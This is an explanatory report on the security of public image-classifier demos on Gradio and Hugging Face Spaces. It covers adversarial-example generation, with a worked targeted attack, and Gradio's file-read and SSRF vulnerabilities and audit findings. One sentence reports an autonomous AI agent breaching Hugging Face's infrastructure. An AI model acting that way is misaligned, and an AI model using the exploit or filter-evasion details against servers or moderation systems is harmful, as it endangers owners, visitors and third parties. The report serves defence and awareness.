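# Security of public image-classifier demos: uploads, repeated queries, compute abuse and hardening

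## How a public image-classifier demo works and what can be attacked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as goldfish or great white shark. Researchers, students and companies often put a classifier behind a web page so that anyone can try it. The visitor uploads a photograph, a server runs the model on it, and the page shows a label. Many of these demos run on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts machine-learning models and small apps built around them, called Spaces. Developers usually build the demos with Gradio, Hugging Face's free Python web framework, which handles the traffic between a visitor's browser and the programmer's code.

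From here on, the running example is an imagined demo that runs ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on a server with one GPU, the graphics processor that does the network's arithmetic. The network sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled photographs. The site labels uploaded images. On request, it also alters an upload until the network assigns it to a class the visitor has chosen, called the target class. The changes are small enough that a person would hardly notice them. An input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example, and the owner offers these to the public to show how easily small changes can fool classifiers.

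The labelling half takes very little code. Gradio's tutorial connects a finished classifier to a web page with a single call, which also limits the display to the top three of the 1,000 classes. One Hugging Face demo, built on the smaller ResNet-18, does everything from downloading the model to opening the page in under twenty statements, none of which deals with security.

### One request, step by step

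In the browser, the visitor picks a file, chooses a target class from a menu, sets the number of alteration steps on a slider and presses a button to send the request. A program can send the same kind of request without using the page. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces as API endpoints*, every Gradio Space is automatically open to other programs as well as to browsers, and it publishes a machine-readable description of the inputs it takes. Even if the slider stops at 100 steps, a script can request a million, and the server will try to run them unless it checks the number itself. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the answer returned.

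On the server, the web framework handles the upload. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) describes three stages. A pre-process function converts the upload into the type the demo's own function expects, that function runs, and a post-process function converts the result into something a browser can display. The visitor controls the file's bytes and name. A server that builds a file path from the name without checking it is open to path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates the path so that the server returns files it should not serve.

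Some demos take a link instead of a file. ONB Labs' *Gradio app for image classification with resnet18* accepts the address of a manifest (a list of images in a format that libraries use), downloads the images and classifies them. A server that follows links from strangers risks server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address they choose, often one inside its own network. A demo with no URL field on its page may still accept links, since Hugging Face's instructions for calling Spaces from a program show a web address in place of a local file.

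The framework then saves the upload as a temporary file. Gradio puts the file in a cache directory, and its guide *Security and File Access* warns that all users of the running app can open any cached file by URL. The URL contains the file's path, so a stranger would first have to learn the path. The guide also advises developers to set the optional limit on upload size. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied the hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. It found that different visitors' requests to one app may share a container (the packaged environment in which the app runs) and that none of the three platforms deletes temporary files between sessions. An attacker who takes over the app can therefore stay in it and wait for the next visitor.

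Software called a decoder then turns the image file into pixels. Image formats are complicated, and the visitor controls every byte of the file, including the header, which states the image's width and height and therefore how much memory it will need. A bug in the decoder can crash the server or, in the worst case, let an attacker run their own commands on it, which is called remote code execution. Cautious owners run the decoder in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised process can reach.

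Resizing and normalisation follow. PyTorch's *resnet50*, the reference page for the software library's version of the network, gives the exact recipe for its current weights:

- resize the picture to 232 pixels (along the shorter side) and cut a 224-by-224 square from the centre;
- rescale each colour value to lie between 0 and 1;
- subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed standard deviation, separately for red, green and blue.

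For a pixel with red at full strength, the last step gives (1 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 2.25. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to roughly 309 by 232, and the crop keeps about 70% of that. The network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers for every upload. The size of the upload therefore doesn't change how much compute the model uses, but it greatly affects every step before the model runs.

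The model has 25,557,032 parameters, or weights, and needs about 4.09 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. It produces 1,000 raw outputs, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1, called scores: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A site can return the scores or only the top class, called the hard label. The scores are much more useful to an attacker. If a small change to a picture raises the target class from 0.010 to 0.012, the attacker can see from the scores that the change helped, even though the hard label stays the same. On ImageNet, the top class is right 80.858% of the time, so about one ordinary photograph in five gets a wrong label even without an attacker.

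If the visitor asked for an altered picture, the server also computes a gradient, which gives the effect of slightly increasing each of the 150,528 numbers on the target class's score. It adjusts the numbers accordingly, runs the model again and repeats. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so the amount of compute used depends on how many steps the visitor chooses.

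Computing a gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights. A visitor to an ordinary demo has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. The running example falls somewhere between the two, because the visitor never sees the weights but can request computation that depends on them.

Some demos also let the visitor choose the model. Offering a fixed menu of three models does little more than use extra GPU memory. A text field that accepts any model's name is riskier, because the server would then download and load a file that a stranger may have prepared, and some model formats can contain code.

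Finally the framework sends the response: labels, scores if the owner allows them, and the altered picture, which Gradio also copies to its cache.

### What there is to lose, and who wants it

Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits, a security company, to audit Gradio. The auditors first asked whether an attacker could steal files from the server, write files anywhere on it, send requests into the internal network, run code or bypass the login. These questions apply to almost any web server. In a classifier demo, an attacker can also target the model, its training data, the GPU and the correctness of the answers.

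GPU time is the easiest of these to price. Hugging Face allows 2 minutes a day on its shared GPUs without a login, 5 with a free account and 40 with a paid one. Paying customers who use up their quota can buy more at $1 for 10 minutes. A self-hosted demo has no such quota unless its owner builds one. Attackers want someone else's GPU for cryptocurrency mining or their own jobs. On Hugging Face the developer pays by default, and Gu and colleagues point out that this makes attacks by visitors cheap.

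The same thief can also use secrets, the passwords and access keys that an app needs for other services. Gu and colleagues counted 132,853 Spaces, or 14.15%, that used at least one. Keys for language-model services were among the secrets that apps most often exposed in their logs, and a thief can use a stolen one to run models on another person's account. The running example could work without any secrets, which would be the best protection against their theft.

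A prankster wants a reaction, and might seek one by sharing a screenshot in which the site labels a politician a bullfrog, or by flooding the site with slow requests so that nobody else can use it. Pranksters who get wrong answers for their own uploads do little harm to the running example, which produces such answers on request. Giving other visitors wrong answers would be worse, but requires control of the server. A prankster with that control, or with just the path of a cached file, could also look through other visitors' uploads, which may include faces, children and documents.

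Competitors want the model and its training data. Model extraction, which is building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, makes sense only if the original is not free. PyTorch offers its ResNet-50 weights as a free 97.8 MB download, so a demo that uses them unchanged has no secret weights to protect, and anyone who downloads the file has white-box access without querying the demo. However, many owners retrain such a network on their own pictures, which makes the weights worth copying, and the scores may also reveal something about those pictures.

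Some attackers use the demo to rehearse an attack on another system, such as a marketplace's upload filter, because failed attempts on the demo have no consequences. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so an image that fools the demo may also get past the filter. The demo's owner loses some GPU time, but the harm falls on a third party who may never learn where the image came from.

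Finally, attackers can use the site to reach other systems. This attracts ordinary intruders with no interest in images, as well as thieves looking for more GPUs. How far they get depends on where the demo runs. Gu and colleagues looked for gaps in the isolation between apps on the three platforms and found none, though all three let an app connect to any outside address over the standard web ports. An intruder on a platform is therefore more likely to move on through the accounts whose keys the app holds. A demo on a university machine may share a network with file stores and other servers, which SSRF alone could be enough to reach. Platforms themselves can also be breached. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*).

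Researchers probe demos too, and their requests may look just like the others in a server's log. Researchers differ in their restraint and in what they do afterwards. Gu and colleagues tested vulnerabilities only on accounts and apps of their own, copied suspicious apps instead of attacking the originals, and reported what they found. Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in bounties.

### Why demos are easier targets than production services

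A demo typically has one author who wanted to show a model to other people, whereas a company that sells image recognition has customer accounts, billing and usually someone responsible for security. In Gu and colleagues' data, 8,462 of the 490,960 Hugging Face accounts with at least one Space (1.72%) belonged to organisations.

Tools such as Gradio cater to authors who are not web developers. Patel (2026) promises readers of the beginner's book *How to Use Gradio with Python* that they can make an interactive web page without becoming JavaScript developers. A single setting instantly creates a public link, even for a demo on the author's own computer (Hugging Face, *A Security Review of Gradio 5*, 2024). Trail of Bits, which audited Gradio, concluded that users of such a simple tool cannot be expected to configure the browser rules that control which other websites may communicate with their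 server. The auditors therefore worked with Gradio's developers on safer defaults. That seems the right place to focus, though the defaults help only people who install the new version.

Demos are also open without a login, because requiring one would defeat their purpose, though often nobody has considered whether to require one. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) includes a small survey of public code that connects robots or similar agents to Gradio and two comparable frameworks, FastAPI and Streamlit. All 11 applications in the final count lacked authentication in some form, which the paper attributes to defaults that leave developers to add protection themselves. This is weak evidence about image classifiers, although their demos use the same frameworks.

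The number of demos depends on what one counts. In October 2024, Hugging Face reported more than 470,000 Gradio apps on Spaces. Gu and colleagues had collected 938,602 public Spaces of all kinds by December 2025. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports growth from one million to 1.44 million between January and August 2026, and an undated Hugging Face page gives a round figure of 2 million.

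These totals overstate the number of working demos, because a Space can contain any web app and some have nothing to do with machine learning. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes 3,501 Spaces that attackers used to advertise fake game cheats. Gradio and Streamlit apps made up 48.61% of the Hugging Face Spaces that Gu and colleagues collected, which is probably a better guide to the share that run code on visitors' input. None of these sources counts image classifiers separately.

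The numbers are much smaller outside the platforms. Bitsight's *Gradio Project Gradio Global Footprint*, based on the security company's scans of the open internet, lists 2,750 Gradio servers in the United States, or 33.6% of the total. That implies about 8,200 worldwide.

Many of these apps run old software. Bitsight found 188 versions of Gradio in use and matched 3,597 servers, about 44%, to a single SSRF flaw. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-28416*, the developers fixed that flaw in version 6.6.0. Gu and colleagues found that 139,475 of the apps they collected from the platforms, or 14.34%, ran Gradio versions with at least one known flaw that permits remote code execution.

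Both figures are based on version numbers. Gu and colleagues warn that theirs measures how slowly owners apply fixes and does not prove that every app is exploitable. For instance, attackers can exploit the vulnerability Bitsight counted only if a demo loads another Space that they control. The running example loads no other Spaces, so if it used an old version of Gradio, it would be among the 3,597 but safe from that attack.

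## Demos that make adversarial images to order

The demo in the running example labels uploaded images and also alters them towards a target class. Several real sites have done this or something similar. They differ mostly in how much of the input the visitor controls, and a site that gives visitors more control has more to secure.

### From fixed digits to any photograph

Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, presented what they believed to be the first visual tool for making adversarial examples. Visitors pick a handwritten digit from a small set rather than uploading an image, then choose an attack algorithm and set its strength with a slider. Some of the algorithms also take a target class, so a visitor can ask for a 6 that the network classifies as a 5. A server with a GPU computes the new digit, and the page shows it next to the original along with the network's scores.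 The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images.

The tool now seems to be one that people run themselves. Norton's instructions, in *AdversarialDNN-Playground*, explain how to start it on one's own machine and give no public address. A February 2026 index entry, awesome.facts.dev's *AdversarialDNN-Playground*, still mentions a live demo but dates the last code change to almost three years earlier.

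Ostrichinator, by Chuan-Yung Tsai, is much closer to the running example. The visitor uploads a photograph, enters the URL of one or asks for a random picture. The visitor then picks one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one of three well-known networks. The server shrinks the picture to 227 by 227 pixels and alters it, usually in less than five minutes. It returns the altered picture, a magnified image of the difference and a heat map of where the change fooled the network. Tsai built the site with the 2014 edition of MATLAB, and it is unclear whether the site still runs.

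The same goes for the web demo that IBM once hosted for its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library of attacks and defences. IBM moved the library to LF AI in July 2020, according to the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. The project also has a Gradio demo, with its code on Hugging Face, that restricts input more than Ostrichinator does. It always attacks the same ten small photographs, one for each class of the CIFAR-10 collection, and computes everything on the server. It has no target menu. One attack alters the pictures to make the classifier give any wrong label, while the other pastes on a patch meant to make it answer "bird". In the sample results shown when the page opens, the patch causes the classifier to label five of the nine other subjects as birds.

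Kenny Song, then a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, released adversarial.js in November 2020, as The Next Web (2020) reported. The visitor chooses one of four networks, which recognise digits, street signs, small pictures of objects and ImageNet photographs, and then picks a target class. The visitor's browser does all the computing. A copy was online on another person's website in May 2026.

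AdVis.js, another browser demo, accepts visitors' own pictures and has a slider that sets how strongly they are altered. A newer hobby project, announced on a forum as *Adversarial attack app! Want to confuse a neural network?*, asks visitors to draw an apple or a pear and then adds adversarial noise to the drawing.

### How the pixels move towards the target class

Norton and Qi define a targeted adversarial example as the input closest to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class. Finding the closest one is hard, so a common shortcut is to fix a distance limit, ε, and search for any image within it that the classifier assigns to that class. Distance can be measured as the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any single pixel value. The method below uses the largest change, so ε is the most that any pixel value may change.

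The server first measures how far the network's output is from the desired answer. If p is the target class's score, the loss is L = −log p, which is 0 when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The server then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The server uses only the sign of the gradient to move each number in the picture by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss.

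After the step, the server checks the distance. Any number that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any number outside the valid brightness range goes back inside it. This is the projection. Written as one formula, with x₀ the original picture, t the target class and Π the projection:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

adversarial.js' *Non-Technical FAQ* gives the untargeted version, which has a plus sign and the loss of the correct class, because its only aim is to make the network wrong. For the targeted version, adversarial.js' *API* page credits two 2016 papers by Kurakin and colleagues.

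Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.50 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network knows only two classes. Its raw output is 6 times the first pixel for goldfish and 8 times the second for great white shark. These outputs are 3.00 and 2.40, so the network classifies the picture as a goldfish and gives shark a score of 0.354. The visitor wants it classified as a shark. The gradient of the loss is (3.87, −5.17), so the loss falls if the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the attack goes as follows.

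| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Goldfish output | Shark output | Shark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 2.76 | 2.72 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.525 |

The third step would have taken the pixels to 0.44 and 0.36, each 0.06 from its starting value, so the projection pulled them back to 0.45 and 0.35. The label still flipped to shark. The projection would undo a fourth step.

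Both pixels moved by the same amount, even though the second has the larger gradient, because the method keeps only the gradient's sign. Every pixel therefore changes by the full amount allowed. The gap between the two outputs shifted by 0.05 × (6 + 8) = 0.70, which turned a deficit of 0.60 into a lead of 0.10.

A change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and a person might notice it. The running example has 150,528 numbers to change instead of two. If its network were also linear, with an average sensitivity of only 0.0012 per number, changing every number by one brightness step would produce the same shift of 0.70. The adversarial.js FAQ gives this accumulation of tiny changes as one explanation for why adversarial examples exist, though Song adds that he isn't sure which explanation is generally accepted. Real networks are not linear, so the server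 recomputes the gradient at every step of the attack.

JSMA, the targeted algorithm in Adversarial-Playground, scales less well. It tries to change as few pixels as possible and examines every pair of pixels before each change. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, and the running example's input would have more than 11 billion. Norton and Qi wrote a variant that skips most pairs and takes a little over half as long on digits, with nearly the same success rate. Even so, a site for photographs would do better not to offer the algorithm.

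### What the server has to check

A request for a label contains a file and little else. A request for an altered picture also contains several values that the page's menus and sliders only appear to restrict. In the running example, the server itself has to check four of them:

- The class index must be a whole number from 0 to 999. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so code that looks up class −1 may quietly aim for class 999, toilet tissue, instead of reporting an error.
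- The step count needs a maximum, or one request could hold the GPU for hours. The right maximum depends on the attack: ART's demo has a slider that ends at 10 for one attack and at 1,000 for the other.
- The distance limit must be an ordinary, finite number with a ceiling. If pixels can move across the whole brightness range, the server may return a picture that no longer resembles the upload, which says nothing about small changes.
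- The model name should be an entry in a fixed list that the server keeps, never a file name or address from the visitor.

Ostrichinator handles most of this well. The visitor sends a number for the network and a number for the class, the server checks both against its own lists, and fixed code turns the network's number into a file name. The attack stops after at most 50 iterations, a limit visitors can't change. Checking the class number matters because the server inserts it into the command line that starts the attack program. If the form had accepted any text there, a visitor could have added their own commands, which is remote code execution.

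The site also has a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors), a 2 MB limit on pictures and a two-second timeout for fetching them from links. It rejects new jobs when its queue is full. None of these measures restricts which addresses a link can point to, so they don't prevent SSRF.

Until version 5.0, Gradio's own drop-down menu did not check submitted values against the permitted ones. It accepted arbitrary values from a custom request even if the developer had switched custom values off, according to GitLab's *GHSA-26jh-r8g2-6fpr* (2024). Ecosyste.ms lists the flaw as low in severity and suggests that owners who cannot upgrade add the check to the demo's own function, before it uses the value. An unlisted class does little damage by itself, but the same kind of gap can expose files on the server if the value reaches a component that returns files, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-47868*.

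The demo's response can also leak information. A labelling demo returns at most 1,000 numbers, while the running example can return a picture made of 150,528. If the decoder is faulty, those pixels may contain leftover data from the server's memory. Even when everything works as intended, subtracting the upload from the altered picture after a single step gives the sign of the gradient for nearly every number, which a visitor with black-box access would otherwise need many queries to estimate. The gradient information matters only if the owner wants to keep the weights private.

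Ostrichinator saves uploads and results in a public folder on its web server and relies on long random names to keep strangers from finding them. Norton and Qi built a prototype that would have saved every picture to disk in a similar way, but they dropped the idea because it used too much space and slowed the page down. Their final version sends the browser 784 pixel values and ten scores, and the browser draws the picture. They made the change for speed, and it cut the average response time from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds. It is also a good privacy measure because no picture files remain on the server.

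### Running the attack in the visitor's browser

Norton and Qi considered running everything in the browser, as Google's TensorFlow Playground, their inspiration, already did. That design let a small server support many users. They decided against it because adversarial examples usually involve larger networks, and in 2017 JavaScript was far too slow for those. Three years later, Song's adversarial.js ran an ImageNet network in the browser, which shifted the hardware demands from the server to the visitor's device. It used MobileNet V2, which is much lighter than ResNet-50. According to its page, an attack takes a few seconds, and the demo may fail outside Google Chrome and will not work on many phones.

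Running the demo on the visitor's computer greatly improves the owner's security, because the server only hands out fixed files. It decodes no uploads, fetches no links and has no GPU for anyone to exhaust. A visitor who asks for a million steps ties up only their own computer. Photographs stay on the visitor's machine, which also protects visitors from one another. An intruder could still replace the page's code with something malicious, as on any website.

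In exchange, every visitor downloads the weights, which gives them white-box access and lets a competitor copy the model without model extraction. This hardly matters for the running example, whose weights are already public, although the file is a lot to download for one demonstration. An owner with a private model could label uploads with that model on the server and run the attack in the browser on a public network, but the altered pictures would not always fool the private model.

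The owner also loses control over how people use the demo. The Next Web quotes Song describing it as an advantage that users can easily inspect code that runs on a static page. Users can also change that code, so they can remove a step limit or add pictures to a fixed set, and anyone can host a copy. Copies can keep a demo available after its author loses interest. Catminusminus's browser demo, in *Adversarial Examples For Fun And Profit*, has not been maintained since its owner archived the code in March 2023, but the code is still available for others to host.

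### Whether such a site helps attackers

Much of the case for these sites is that they add little to what people can already do. ART alone had 39 attack modules by April 2024. Course notes such as the University of Toronto's *Adversarial Examples* explain a targeted attack with working code, and the weights of good networks are free. Anyone who can program a little can reproduce on their own computer whatever the running example does, with no step limit and no record in its logs.

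Song (2020) also argued, in *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples*, that a demo might persuade more people who run machine-learning systems to defend them. Researchers had published thousands of papers on the problem, yet few of these people spent anything on defenses, which he attributed partly to the knowledge being stuck in the research literature. A demo could show them a stop sign being turned into a 120 km/h sign. The adversarial.js FAQ gives a similar answer to whether the library is a risk, noting that several heavily used attack libraries already existed and that this one was for building awareness.

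But Song also promoted the demo as needing "no installation, no manual". That suits busy engineers and also people who want to get a picture past a filter but cannot program. Free code is of no use to people who can't program unless someone gives it a simple interface. Song's own list of possible abuses includes impersonating people to face-recognition systems and evading content moderation. So the fact that everything is already public doesn't rule out the demo helping unskilled attackers.

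How much those attackers gain depends on the images a demo gives them. Adversarial-Playground produces a tiny grey digit, which is worthless to them. Ostrichinator accepts any photograph, its classes include rifles and revolvers, and it has an advanced mode that attacks several networks at once. A seller of banned goods could use it, without any expertise, to alter a photograph and then try the result on a marketplace's filter. The altered photograph would be small, and it might well fail because the filter is a different model.

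Demos with fixed pictures seem easy to justify, and those that alter uploads need a better reason. Tsai had one for Ostrichinator, which asked visitors to fill in a survey comparing the networks' judgement with human vision. Such a survey is more useful with a wide range of pictures. The owner of the running example only wants to show that small changes fool classifiers, and a gallery of a few dozen photographs with all 1,000 target classes would show this just as well. The labelling half could still accept uploads, and would still need a well-protected decoder, but nobody could use the site to alter their own photographs.

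## Gradio and Hugging Face Spaces: flaws in the web framework

Replacing uploads with a gallery would make the running example safer, but the site would still depend on its web framework. If the owner uses Gradio, strangers' requests pass through a lot of code that the owner did not write and has probably never read. The security company Corgea lists 80 advisories for Gradio up to June 2026, but many are duplicates, leaving a little under 50 separate flaws. Several of these let any visitor read files on the server, including the keys to the owner's other accounts.

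### How a function becomes a website

A developer using Gradio writes an ordinary Python function, such as one that takes a picture and returns a list of labels, then chooses components for its input and output. Components are ready-made page elements, such as an image box. Gradio generates the web page from these components and creates routes, the server addresses where the page sends requests. One route accepts uploads, another queues calls to the function, and a third sends files back to the browser.

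The file route should serve files only from the temporary directory where Gradio keeps uploads and results. The same disk holds the demo's code, the model's weights and the operating system's files, so a flaw in the check that keeps requests inside the directory could expose them.

Owners can put a demo online by running it on their own server, publishing it as a Space or creating a share link. Trail of Bits explains how share links work. Gradio, running on the owner's computer, requests the address of a relay from a server that belongs to the Gradio team, then opens a lasting connection to the relay, called a tunnel. When a visitor opens the share link, the relay passes the request through the tunnel and returns the response. The owner doesn't need to rent a server, but a laptop that holds private files may be processing strangers' requests.

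A Space runs the owner's code on Hugging Face's machines. The owner can enter any secrets the code needs in the Space's settings, and Spaces passes them to the app as environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This is better than writing secrets into the source code, which anyone can read in a public Space. However, Linux also presents a program's environment variables as a file at a standard path, so a visitor who can read any file on the server can read every secret, even if the owner never saved one to disk.

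### Two flaws that let visitors read any file

In December 2023, the security company Horizon3 reported two flaws of this kind to Hugging Face. They are listed as CVE-2023-51449 and CVE-2024-1561 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* reprints Horizon3's account of both.

CVE-2023-51449 was a path traversal flaw in the file route of Gradio 4.0 to 4.10. Before sending a file, the server checked that the requested path was inside the temporary directory, but the check did not account for subfolders. A visitor could create a subfolder through the upload route, then request a path that started there and led out of the temporary directory to anywhere on the disk.

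The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Vulners' *GHSA-6QM2-WPXQ-7QH2*, mentions two limits on the attack. It did not work by typing an ordinary web address into a browser, so the attacker needed a tool that sends requests exactly as written, but such tools are free and common. The attacker also had to know the file's path. This gives other visitors' photographs some protection, but it does not protect secrets in the environment file, because that file's path is standard.

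Gradio had already fixed a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2023-34239. Horizon3 found that its attack also worked on versions before 3.33, which contained that earlier flaw. The developers seem to have reintroduced the problem when they reorganised the code for version 4.0.

CVE-2024-1561 had a different cause. Gradio has a route that components use to call functions on the server while a visitor is using the page. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-1561* (2024), this route let a visitor call any function of a component with any arguments. One of these functions copied a file into the temporary directory, so a visitor could copy any file on the disk and then download the copy through the file route. Better path checking in the file route would not have helped, because the copy was already in the temporary directory.

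This second flaw affected versions 3.47 to 4.12. Horizon3's version ranges imply that, among versions before 4.13, only 3.33 to 3.46 were safe from both attacks. Version 4.13 was still vulnerable to another flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-345*, that let visitors to public demos read files. The developers fixed it in version 4.19.2.

The running example has no secrets, so an attacker who read its environment file would learn little. If its owner had retrained the network on private pictures, the weights would be a more valuable target. The attacker could download them as a single file, which is much quicker than model extraction and gives an exact copy. A share link could also expose the owner's personal documents.

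### Fixed in Gradio, still open on Spaces

Gradio's developers released a fix for the first flaw three days after Horizon3's report and added a fix for the second to the code within a week. But neither fix reached demos that were already online, because a Space keeps the Gradio version set in its settings file until the owner changes it.

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and said the company suspected that the intruder had reached some Spaces' secrets. Hugging Face revoked some of the access tokens among those secrets and told users to replace their keys. On 2 June, Horizon3 restarted the test Space it had built the previous December. The Space still ran Gradio 4.10, and the old attacks still revealed its secrets. Horizon3 then looked at other Spaces and found that a substantial portion were also out of date.

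Hugging Face did not say how the intruder got in, so the intruder may not have used any of these flaws. Horizon3 wrote that it had no idea whether anyone had used its method. It did establish that the method was available at the time, and that replacing a stolen key would not have helped an owner who put the new key in the same outdated Space.

Hugging Face spent the next week protecting old Spaces without waiting for their owners to act. It added filter rules to block requests that resembled attacks on six known file-reading flaws, and Horizon3 tested the rules by trying to bypass them. Hugging Face also emailed owners of outdated Spaces and added a warning to the site. In the post on Security Boulevard, Horizon3 cautioned that the filter would stop only unskilled attackers using ready-made tools, and expected others to bypass it. The filter does not protect demos on other servers or behind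 share links.

CVE-2024-1561 did not appear in the CVE catalogue until mid-April 2024, more than three months after the fix, partly because of delays in assigning a number. During that time, a scanner that compares installed software with the catalogue would have missed the flaw. Owners who installed each new version of Gradio would have been safe from it.

### When a link takes the place of a file

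In the last releases of Gradio 3, CVE-2024-1561 also allowed SSRF. A visitor could call another function that made the server download a web page into the temporary directory, then retrieve the page from there.

Programs can send a Gradio demo a picture's web address instead of a file, and the server then downloads the picture. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1413* (2026) describes a flaw in this feature, found in version 4.21.0. The server fetched the address given in the request without adequate checks. The flaw dates from 2024, despite the entry's 2026 number.

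Suppose the example demo runs on a university server, and the same network has an administration page that requires no password because outsiders can't reach it. An attacker sends the demo a request with the page's address in place of a picture. The demo can reach the page, so it downloads a copy and saves it as an upload. The decoder will probably reject the file, but the copy may already be in the temporary directory, where the attacker can fetch it through the file route. Security researchers call this a full-read SSRF because the attacker sees the response.

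On a rented cloud machine, the usual target of SSRF is the metadata service, an internal address where the machine can get information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. The service answers requests that come from the machine, and these include SSRF requests. Depending on what the credentials permit, an attacker may be able to use them to read the owner's stored data or start new machines at the owner's expense.

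An attacker can benefit from SSRF even without seeing the fetched page. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1419* (2026) describes another old Gradio flaw, in which the server's reply differed depending on whether an internal port (a numbered connection point on a machine) was open. An attacker could map the internal network by sending many such requests. The entry gives this flaw a severity of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the flaw that let the server fetch addresses without checking them.

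SSRF has been a persistent problem in Gradio. At least eight of the separate flaws in Corgea's list involve it. This may be partly because the framework accepts addresses in several places, and each needs its own check or a shared one.

### The 2024 audit

Until 2024, Gradio's developers mostly fixed flaws as outsiders reported them. In July 2024, before the release of Gradio 5, Trail of Bits audited the framework, which took four weeks of work. *Hugging Face Gradio* (Trail of Bits, 2024) lists 27 findings: 8 of high severity, 1 medium, 11 low, 6 informational and 1 undetermined. They cover demos on the owner's own computer, demos on Spaces and other servers, share links, and the automated system that builds and publishes Gradio.

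Six of the high-severity findings were in the Gradio server. One was a full-read SSRF in the route that queues calls to the demo's function, the same route as in the 2024 flaw above. Another let output components leak server files in very simple demos.

A third flaw was that Gradio accepted web pages, scripts and SVG files, which are drawings that can contain scripts. An attacker could upload one and send its address to a victim, whose browser would run the script as if it were part of the demo's own site. On a demo with a login, the attacker could then take over the victim's account. The running example has no accounts, but a script there could still show visitors a fake page under the site's real address.

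A race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of two requests, was the most direct threat to other visitors' uploads. When a visitor opens a Gradio page, the browser receives settings that include the address it should send requests to. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could interfere with these settings and redirect the visitor's traffic to the attacker's server. Any photograph the visitor then uploaded would go to the attacker, who would not need to guess a file path. This attack would matter even for the running example, because its visitors might well upload pictures of their families.

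The last two high-severity findings in the server affected demos that were not public. Browsers normally limit what one website can read from another, and Gradio relaxed those limits too far. If the owner of a private demo with a login visited a malicious website, that site could steal the owner's access token through the browser.

Share links had the most far-reaching flaw. A misconfigured web server run by the Gradio team exposed services that should have been reachable only from the machine itself. Trail of Bits used one of them, which controlled the container software Docker, to gain root access, or full control of the machine. That machine sends each demo owner's computer the address of the relay to use. An attacker with the same access could have sent the address of a malicious relay instead and recorded the traffic of share-link demos everywhere, including uploads. Owners could not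 have prevented this, however carefully they wrote their own code.

The tunnel was also poorly encrypted, so someone able to intercept the connection could read and change what passed through it. Gradio did not verify the tunnel program it downloaded to the owner's computer, a flaw the auditors rated low severity. If an attacker had replaced that program, the owner's computer would have run the replacement.

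The findings about the build system matter because more than 6 million people a month were installing Gradio at the time, by Hugging Face's count. The system referred to outside scripts by a movable label instead of an exact version, so whoever controlled a script could have changed it unnoticed. A separate researcher reported that outsiders could run their own code in the build system and extract its secrets. An attacker who altered a release in this way would have reached the demo owners who upgrade promptly.

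### What Gradio 5 changed, and what came later

Gradio 5, released on 9 October 2024, fixed all the problems that Trail of Bits had found, and the auditors checked the fixes. The developers encrypted the tunnel and deleted a lot of old code from the share-link server. They also added automated tests, including fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing had already found faults during the audit.

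Hugging Face acknowledged that nobody can prove a program has no vulnerabilities, and the list of advisories has kept growing. Corgea's entries for 2025 include a way round the setting that blocks access to chosen paths and a flaw that allowed unauthorised copying of files. The 2026 advisories mostly affect particular setups:

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Setups affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27167 | Steal the owner's Hugging Face token | Demos outside Spaces that have a Hugging Face login button, with a token stored on the server |
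| CVE-2026-28414 | Read files on the server | Windows servers with Python 3.13 or later |
| CVE-2026-28415 | Redirect a user to another website | Spaces with a login button |
| CVE-2026-28416 | Make the server fetch internal addresses | Demos that load a Space the attacker controls |
| CVE-2026-49119 | Read files outside the permitted folder | Demos with the FileExplorer component |
| CVE-2026-59806 | Redirect users, or cause requests to internal addresses | Versions before 6.20.0 |

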